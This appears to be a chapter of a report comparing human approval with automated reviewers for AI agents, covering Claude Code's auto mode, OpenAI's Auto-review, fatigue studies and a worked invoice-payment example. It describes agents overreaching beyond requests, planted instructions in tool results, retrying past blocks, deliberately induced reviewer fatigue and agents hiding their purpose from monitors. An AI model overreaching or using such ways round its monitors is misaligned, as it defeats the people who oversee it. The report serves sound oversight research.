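In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier model that allows or blocks each action replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that compared the classifier with human review.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

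The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

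If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two did not fail independently. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

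The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session, which would help separate the two explanations.

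The sample is large enough that chance is a minor concern, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.5% to 15.7% around the 13.6%. The setting matters more. Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to its default, and the testers were not working on their own systems. Someone in a disposable test environment has little to protect and may approve a command that they would refuse at work. Consistent with this, 82.2% of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

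### What users do outside the experiment

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the roughly 93% it reported earlier. This rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests users catch, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were harmful. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a question holds their attention.

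Many users have also chosen to see fewer permission requests, and a check that they disable for convenience catches nothing while it is off. In 62% of cases, a user had at some point switched off permission checks or set the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The file study found the same behaviour behind 80 of its 290 reports.

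Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and another model graded the harm. The difference is consistent with the experiment but does not independently confirm the size of the effect. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

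### Independent studies

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured a much higher detection rate. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

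| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides what to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Several differences between the experiments could explain why people blocked 59.6% in this one and only 13.6% in Anthropic's. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants were often reminded to refuse. The prompts described each action in ordinary language and included the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. Sessions were also short, averaging about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. The actions were milder too. Participants who had to decide on every action approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, and many people would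 not consider that call a mistake.

The second group's result is more troubling for escalation. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to a person in every case, but the participants approved 46% of them. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to ten did not improve their decisions, at least in so short a session.

Rules set in advance did not help either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made its request, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Only ten of 35 people chose "never" for access to private data, where it would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary one. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's sense of control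 cannot replace a measured detection rate.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so these figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's 13.6%, but they point in the same direction. 76.6% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, suggesting that people ration their attention sensibly, though this helps only if they recognise such requests.

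### Checking without finding the fault

An attentive reviewer can still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the supplied automatic tests in two others, and had a defect that made the tests fail visibly in the remaining two. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not prove the code correct.

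Participants readily found the faults that the tests exposed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
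| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. Most of the failures were therefore not careless approvals. In one task, the code had to total a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. An invoice clerk can fail in the same way by carefully checking the arithmetic and the supplier's address but not whether the goods arrived.

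Participants seldom realized they were missing anything, and in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they did not (5.8 minutes).

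Participants seemed to be more attentive for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. They also note that the tasks were short and that the chance of finding a defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Participants knew that little depended on the outcome, and one said they would have checked more in high-stakes work.

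A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants and an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants followed a detailed list of the agent's steps. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The last study tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the answers whose errors they had missed.

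When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. This supports OpenAI's narrower display, which leaves out the agent's reasoning. But participants also felt lost when a display separated the answer from the steps behind it. At the payment gate, the clerk could read the original documents first and then open the agent's explanation.

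### A model of reviewer capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns approval fatigue into a formula:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *r*(*ℓ*) is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action at the *ℓ*-th review. *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before scrutiny starts to fall. The slope *s* is the reliability lost with each review beyond *C*, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the minimum reliability. With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.2, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops to 0.5 at the 50th review and stays at 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

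Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and escalated those at or above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through if the software didn't escalate it or if a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when everything is escalated |
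|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything is therefore worse than escalating about 64% of actions, because the extra requests use up attention the reviewer needs for more dangerous ones.

No person reviewed any of the actions in this simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the advantage of escalating less follows from that assumption. A reviewer whose attention declined more slowly might do best by seeing everything. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, a much higher share than most companies would see. The experiment with the testers does support a steep decline, since their detection rate fell by about 70% after 50 prompts.

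An attacker could cause the fatigue deliberately. Turan simulated a malicious action hidden among harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but with around 250 its success rate matched the highest rate it reached when 88% were escalated. A fraudster could try this on the invoice company by sending dozens of odd but genuine-looking bills before the forged one.

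Turan limits the argument to decisions on which reasonable people disagree. It excludes cases like bank fraud, where the facts eventually show who was right. For those cases, Turan advises measuring the person and the software against the facts and using whichever is better. The invoice company usually finds out about wrong payments eventually, so after a few months it can replace the assumed curve with its own records. Until then, it can use the formula to compare workloads but not to predict losses.

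### How many invoices to review

Under the gating rule, the measured detection rates give very different answers for the payment gate, where a review costs 3 euros:

| Detection rate | Source | Loss averted per review, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.00 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 2.72 |
| 39.4% | Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 7.89 |
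| 59.6% | Yan, people who approved every action | 11.92 |

At 13.6%, the company spends 3 euros on each review to save 2.72 euros, so it would lose 280 euros a day by reviewing all 1,000 invoices. None of these rates comes from invoice clerks. The clerks resemble Anthropic's testers because wrong payments are rare, and Yan's participants because anyone can read a payment's recipient and amount. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. The company would be unwise to base its budget on any of these rates.

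It can make the gate much less sensitive to the detection rate by reviewing fewer invoices. Suppose the software ranks invoices by risk, using signs such as a recently changed bank account or a missing delivery record, and the 100 riskiest contain four of the day's five wrong payments. Reviewing only those takes a tenth of the time:

| | All 1,000 invoices | The 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 50 hours | 5 hours |
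| Review cost | 3,000 euros | 300 euros |
| Loss averted at 13.6% detection | 2,720 euros | 2,176 euros |
| Loss averted at 60% detection | 12,000 euros | 9,600 euros |

The smaller review is better value at both detection rates. Even at 60% detection, checking the other 900 invoices would cost 2,700 euros and prevent only 2,400 euros in losses, because they contain a single wrong payment.

This comparison assumes that clerks are equally good in both cases, which is probably unfair to the smaller review. With Turan's curve and a capacity of 25, seven clerks who each review 143 invoices would catch an average of 45% of the five wrong payments, or about 2.2. One clerk who reviews the 100 riskiest invoices would catch 56% of the four wrong payments among them, also about 2.2. The company would get the same result with a tenth of the work. One in every 25 invoices the clerk sees would be wrong,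 instead of one in every 200, which should help the clerk stay vigilant.

All of this depends on the ranking. If the top 100 contained only one of the five wrong payments, reviewing them would still pay for itself at 13.6% detection, but the other four would go out without anyone seeing them. The ranking is itself a form of automated review, and large AI companies already depend on this kind of selection. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and AI monitors do most of the selecting.

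### Remedies for weak review

Reviewing an agent's plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The 39% rejection rate for plans looks promising, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a danger. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust in the agent. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, although the agent may depart from it. Plan review suits a one-off task such as moving the supplier database to a new system. It would do little for daily payments, because the plan to pay every matching invoice is the same whether or not an invoice is forged.

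Reviewers can be required to record their own answer before they see the agent's, which addresses anchoring. Before the payment screen shows the agent's proposal, the clerk could enter the amount and the last four digits of the account from the order and the supplier's file. The software would then compare these entries with the proposed payment. The clerk would need a copy of the supplier's file that the agent cannot edit. Clerks can't enter these details just by clicking, but the extra work would be tolerable for 100 invoices and hardly tolerable for 1,000. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

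The company could measure the detection rate directly by planting fake incorrect invoices in the queue and counting how many the clerks reject. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this kind of test, along with tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and how often reviewers overrule the system. Planting five invoices a day would give 100 in a month of 20 working days, and reviewing them would cost 300 euros. If the clerks caught 40 of them, the true rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to show that the gate saves more than it costs. With only 20 planted invoices and eight caught, the range would be about 20% to 60%.

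The payment program needs a list of the planted invoices so that it never pays one, and the clerks must not be able to see that list. An invoice planted in the clerk's queue tests only the clerk, while one sent to the company's email address also tests the ranking that decides whether a clerk sees it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a broader test in which AI developers place deliberate flaws throughout agent activity and count those that neither the monitors nor the staff identify.

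Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it, because they make faults less rare, but the evidence is indirect. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that rise could be due to practice, and the brief effect of a visible failure suggests that occasional reminders would not be enough. The clerks may also learn to recognise the planted invoices, in which case the measured rate would overstate how many real errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. If a missed invoice counts against a clerk's pay, the clerk has a reason to reject anything unusual, and genuine suppliers will be paid late.

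Rotation and breaks are ways to counter fatigue. Under Turan's curve, two clerks who each review 50 of the 100 riskiest invoices would catch 87% of the wrong payments among them, compared with 56% for one clerk who reviews all 100. The formula exaggerates the benefit by treating fresh reviewers as perfect, and it does not account for how long a tired reviewer needs to recover. Rotation also makes clerks less familiar with each supplier, so a clerk who sees a supplier's invoices only every third week is less likely to notice that one looks wrong.

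*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for people to counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The clerks might match 20 invoices a day by hand, without seeing the agent's result. This would keep them in practice and provide an independent check on the agent, but it would take up some of the labour the company bought the agent to save.

A reviewer who does not benefit from an approval has one less reason to grant it, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing such a reviewer. Coding agents are usually supervised by someone who does benefit, since the person who approves each command is also waiting for the work to finish. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. The invoice company can assign approvals to a clerk outside the purchasing department and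 drop any target for the number of invoices approved per hour. That clerk will have less reason to approve a payment without checking it, but will also know less about the goods and may have to phone the warehouse to ask whether they arrived.

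## Automated reviewers in place of human ones

An automated reviewer is a rule set or model that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person. It can check every action without fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Whether the invoice company still needs a clerk at the payment gate depends partly on the kind of reviewer, because some replace the clerk's judgement and others only select which actions reach the clerk.

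### Rules, judging models and filters

The simplest automated reviewer is a set of fixed rules, such as the payment program's account list and caps. Ordinary code applies them, so the same payment always gets the same answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested this kind of check on 9,930 shell commands, which are text instructions to an operating system. The rules caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Checking only each command's grammar and whether the program existed caught half of the errors with no false alarms. But a command that deletes the wrong database is still valid, so these figures don't measure how well rules detect dangerous commands.

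A second kind of reviewer is a model that judges each action against what the user asked for. It can handle cases that no rule covers, such as an agent that was asked to tidy a folder and starts deleting a colleague's files. It can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

A model can also act as a filter that decides which actions a person reviews. The share of bad actions stopped is then the model's detection rate multiplied by the person's. If the model flags 90% of wrong payments and a clerk stops 60% of those, together they stop 54%. If the model blocked payments itself, it would stop the full 90%, but no one would correct its false alarms. Human review was the weak step in Yan's experiment, where participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model sent them.

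### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option for people who were tired of permission prompts. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, which sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has always allowed, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any shell command.
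2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because people can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier model. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside services and files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning and leans towards blocking. Actions it clears go ahead, but if it flags one, the model goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

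The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose an agent reads a file that tells it to send passwords to a website, and obeys. Even without the file, the classifier can recognise that the user did not ask for this. However, it cannot check where the agent got its information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

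Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it received the explanations and results as well, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier has more than twenty rules on what to block, including irreversible deletion, switching off logs and searching for usable credentials. A rule against searching for credentials might have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used a token from an unrelated file. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside address. It had also begun giving the classifier more information,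 such as whether code is going to a public or private destination.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handoff and can refuse it. The classifier checks again when the second agent finishes, because something that agent read may have manipulated it, but at this point the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

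After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns control to a person. If the agent is running in a mode with no one to ask, the software ends the process instead.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review* describes it as a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same, but a second agent, instead of a person, answers requests to cross them. Actions that the sandbox already permits run without review.

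Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* why OpenAI uses a separate reviewer. Training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve the reviewer separately.

Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person therefore had to answer three requests, instead of the 720 that the sandbox alone would have left. Most of the reduction in requests still came from the sandbox, which kept about 93% of the actions from needing review.

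Auto-review's model receives some of what Anthropic removes, including tool results and the messages that the agent shows to the user. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore confirm that job 123 came from a real list, but text planted in a tool result can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

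The software interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn. A user can overrule a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks the new attempt and can refuse again. OpenAI reports review timeouts to the agent separately from refusals and notes that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

OpenAI gives firmer advice to developers who build their own agents for cybersecurity work. It says they should refuse actions by default when a review times out and pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for human review. OpenAI also notes that agents built with its developer tools don't include Auto-review automatically, so the invoice company would have to add a reviewer itself.

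### Error rates and rare dangers

Anthropic tested its original classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

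The second stage removes about 19 out of 20 false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is only about nine of the 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

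Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces more false alarms than catches when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the classifier blocks about eight of them, along with 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 40. Only one in six blocked calls is then dangerous. The proportion changes greatly with the frequency of danger:

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Dangerous calls blocked | Dangerous calls that run | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that are dangerous |
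|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Forty false alarms are tolerable for a coding agent because each usually leads to just one retry. The first stage alone would stop about one more of the 10 dangerous calls, but would also raise roughly 800 more false alarms.

Retries also give a determined agent more chances. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and judged each one independently, an agent that kept trying would succeed before its third refusal in 43% of cases (1 − 0.83³). This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the agent is told not to work around a block, but it shows why a limit on refusals is needed.

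OpenAI's published rates look better, but they come from material that is easier to score. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering, although the researchers consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for agent monitors, but a single refusal anywhere in a run counted as success. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but this measures agreement with users, who approve some things they shouldn't.

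### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic published results from two outside companies in August. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot that also included existing benchmarks.

| Tester | Who paid | Versions | Result |
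|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Claude Code 2.1.205, Codex 0.144.5 | No attack succeeded against auto mode; 5.83% succeeded against Auto-review |
| Apollo Research | Not disclosed by Anthropic | Before and after Anthropic's changes | Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |

The first result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all of them without the classifier. More attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the comparison. The ten attempts at each attack are unlikely to be independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, 72 failed attacks would still be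 compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

Apollo's result is more informative because Anthropic never had access to part of the test set. On that part, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

University researchers have reported much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about scope, such as a request to cancel "the stale jobs" when only some of them belonged to the user. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

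Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it sometimes changed the underlying records directly. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the test placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. The gap in coverage matters regardless of the test's design. If the invoice company kept its supplier accounts in a file in the agent's project folder, auto mode would treat a change of bank details as a routine edit.

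A reviewer that reads only the text of a command has another weakness, since the same command can do different things in different places. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a request to clear out temporary files deletes only those files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script that the command starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks with such hidden harm and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent model running with no approval. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result applies more to auto mode's design than to Anthropic's product.

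Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, first runs each command in an isolated environment without network access, then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues used Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, harm fell to 6.9%, and the reviewer blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. In their own test software, a reviewer that had to predict the effects instead of seeing a report of them prevented at least as much harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

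The invoice company could check a change to a supplier record the same way, by making the change in a copy and comparing it with the original. It could not try out a payment this way, because Caper can only undo effects that stay inside its environment.

### Whether a model can replace the reviewer

A company that replaces its human reviewers with a model assumes that the model will miss less than people would, that the published tests resemble the dangers the company faces, that the model won't repeat the agent's mistakes, and that someone will handle the cases the model cannot judge.

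The best-supported claim is that people miss more than automated reviewers, at least when they click through prompts all day. The comparison of flagged sessions also favours auto mode, though it covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. But Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers when the prompts were clear and few, and a specialist with enough time might do better still. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Its advice to review high-stakes production changes personally also applies to a payment run of 4 million euros a day.

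It is harder to tell how closely the tests resemble real danger. Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the type of case, ranging from 5.7% on synthetic leaks to 81.0% on vague requests, and none of the tests involved invoices. The company would have to measure its own reviewer, for example by replaying past invoices whose outcome it knows. Replaying them costs much less with a model than with clerks, though the record will omit undiscovered frauds.

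A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, which can happen when both run on the same model. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the user had chosen for the agent, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Ji and colleagues' agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6, so their test used the same model for the agent and the classifier.

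Using a different model for the reviewer doesn't help if it and the agent lack the same fact. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the two models came from different companies, but neither had necessarily read the code that a command would start. Similarly, an invoice reviewer that receives only the invoice and the order, however capable, cannot tell that the goods never arrived.

The agent and the reviewer can also misread the user in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history, but an overeager agent may treat the request as permission, and the classifier may make the same mistake. Removing the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier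 but doesn't prevent this shared error.

Tests in which researchers insert the dangerous actions cannot detect errors that the agent and its reviewer share, because the agent did not make the mistake itself. Auto mode missed between 5.7% and 12% of the dangerous actions in such tests. When the agent overreached on its own, auto mode missed 17% of these actions in Anthropic's sample and 70.3% of those that the classifier examined in Ji and colleagues' test. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would vague requests that are hard for any reviewer to judge, and the published tests don't separate the two explanations.

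Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that deliberately conceals its purpose, because such an agent could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

The last assumption, that someone handles what the model cannot judge, is only partly true of either product. Both bring in a person after repeated refusals, but nobody hears about an action that the reviewer wrongly allows the first time. In an unattended pipeline, auto mode would end the process instead, and the invoice would remain unpaid until an employee noticed.

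An automated reviewer can do harm by refusing an action. Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's finding that auto mode had let a harmful program start and then, in a few runs, blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. The invoice company should therefore never require a reviewer's permission to halt payments.

When auto mode launched, Willison objected that an AI-based safeguard gives no firm guarantee, and said he would rather rely on a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. In August he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. His preference for a sandbox is compatible with using a reviewer as well. OpenAI also treats the sandbox as the main limit, and advises users who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox boundary before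 making the reviewer more lenient.

### A reviewer for the invoice pipeline

The invoice company can use fixed rules for checks such as the account, the caps and duplicate invoice numbers, and have a model examine the payments that pass. Suppose the model performs as well as auto mode did in Anthropic's own tests, which is a generous assumption for a different kind of work. Of the 1,000 daily invoices, it would hold about four of the five wrong ones and about four correct ones. The wrong payments it missed would cost about 3,400 euros a day, compared with 20,000 without a reviewer.

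A clerk would then check eight invoices instead of 100 or 1,000, which would cost 24 euros a day at the usual three minutes each. But a clerk who detects 60% of wrong payments would release 40% of the ones the model had correctly held, or about 6,600 euros' worth. The company can afford a more thorough check when half of the held invoices are wrong. Spending twenty minutes on each, including a call to the supplier on the number already on file, would cost 160 euros a day.

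But if the model performed as it did on the vague requests in Ji and colleagues' test, it would hold about 317 correct invoices and only one or two wrong ones, and the clerk would again have to review hundreds of mostly harmless cases. Before relying on the model, the company should run it for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with those of the clerks and with the payments that later prove wrong. The company should also give the model the warehouse's delivery records and a copy of the supplier file that the agent cannot edit, so that the model can catch mistakes the agent could not have noticed.

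## Who may approve an action and who answers for it

Companies often say a pipeline has a "human in the loop" if a person approves anything in it. The phrase can refer to four different things. Permission is the right to approve an action under the company's rules. Ability is having the knowledge and information to judge the action. Power is being able to stop it. Liability is bearing the consequences if the action is wrong.

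One person can approve a payment while another answers for it. Suppose a cleaning firm bills the invoice company 9,000 euros for a month's work. The contract sets the price at 6,000, but someone typed 9,000 into the purchase order, so the agent finds that the invoice and the order match. The payment goes to a clerk, who approves it without being able to check the contract, which only the purchasing department can open.

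| | Does the clerk have it? |
|---|---|
| Permission | Yes, for payments up to 10,000 euros |
| Ability to judge | No, because the only document that shows the overcharge is out of reach |
| Power to stop | In part: the clerk can reject this payment but not halt the payment run |
| Liability | The company loses 3,000 euros unless the supplier repays it, but the clerk's name is on the approval |

More training or more time would not have helped this clerk. The company could show the contract price on the approval screen, or send questions about price to the purchasing manager. If it does neither, the clerk can still confirm that the account is right and that the cleaners came, and the company should record the approval as covering only those two points.

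The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models also separates roles. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers have to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They also have to give the people responsible appropriate resources, including access to information, which the clerk lacked.

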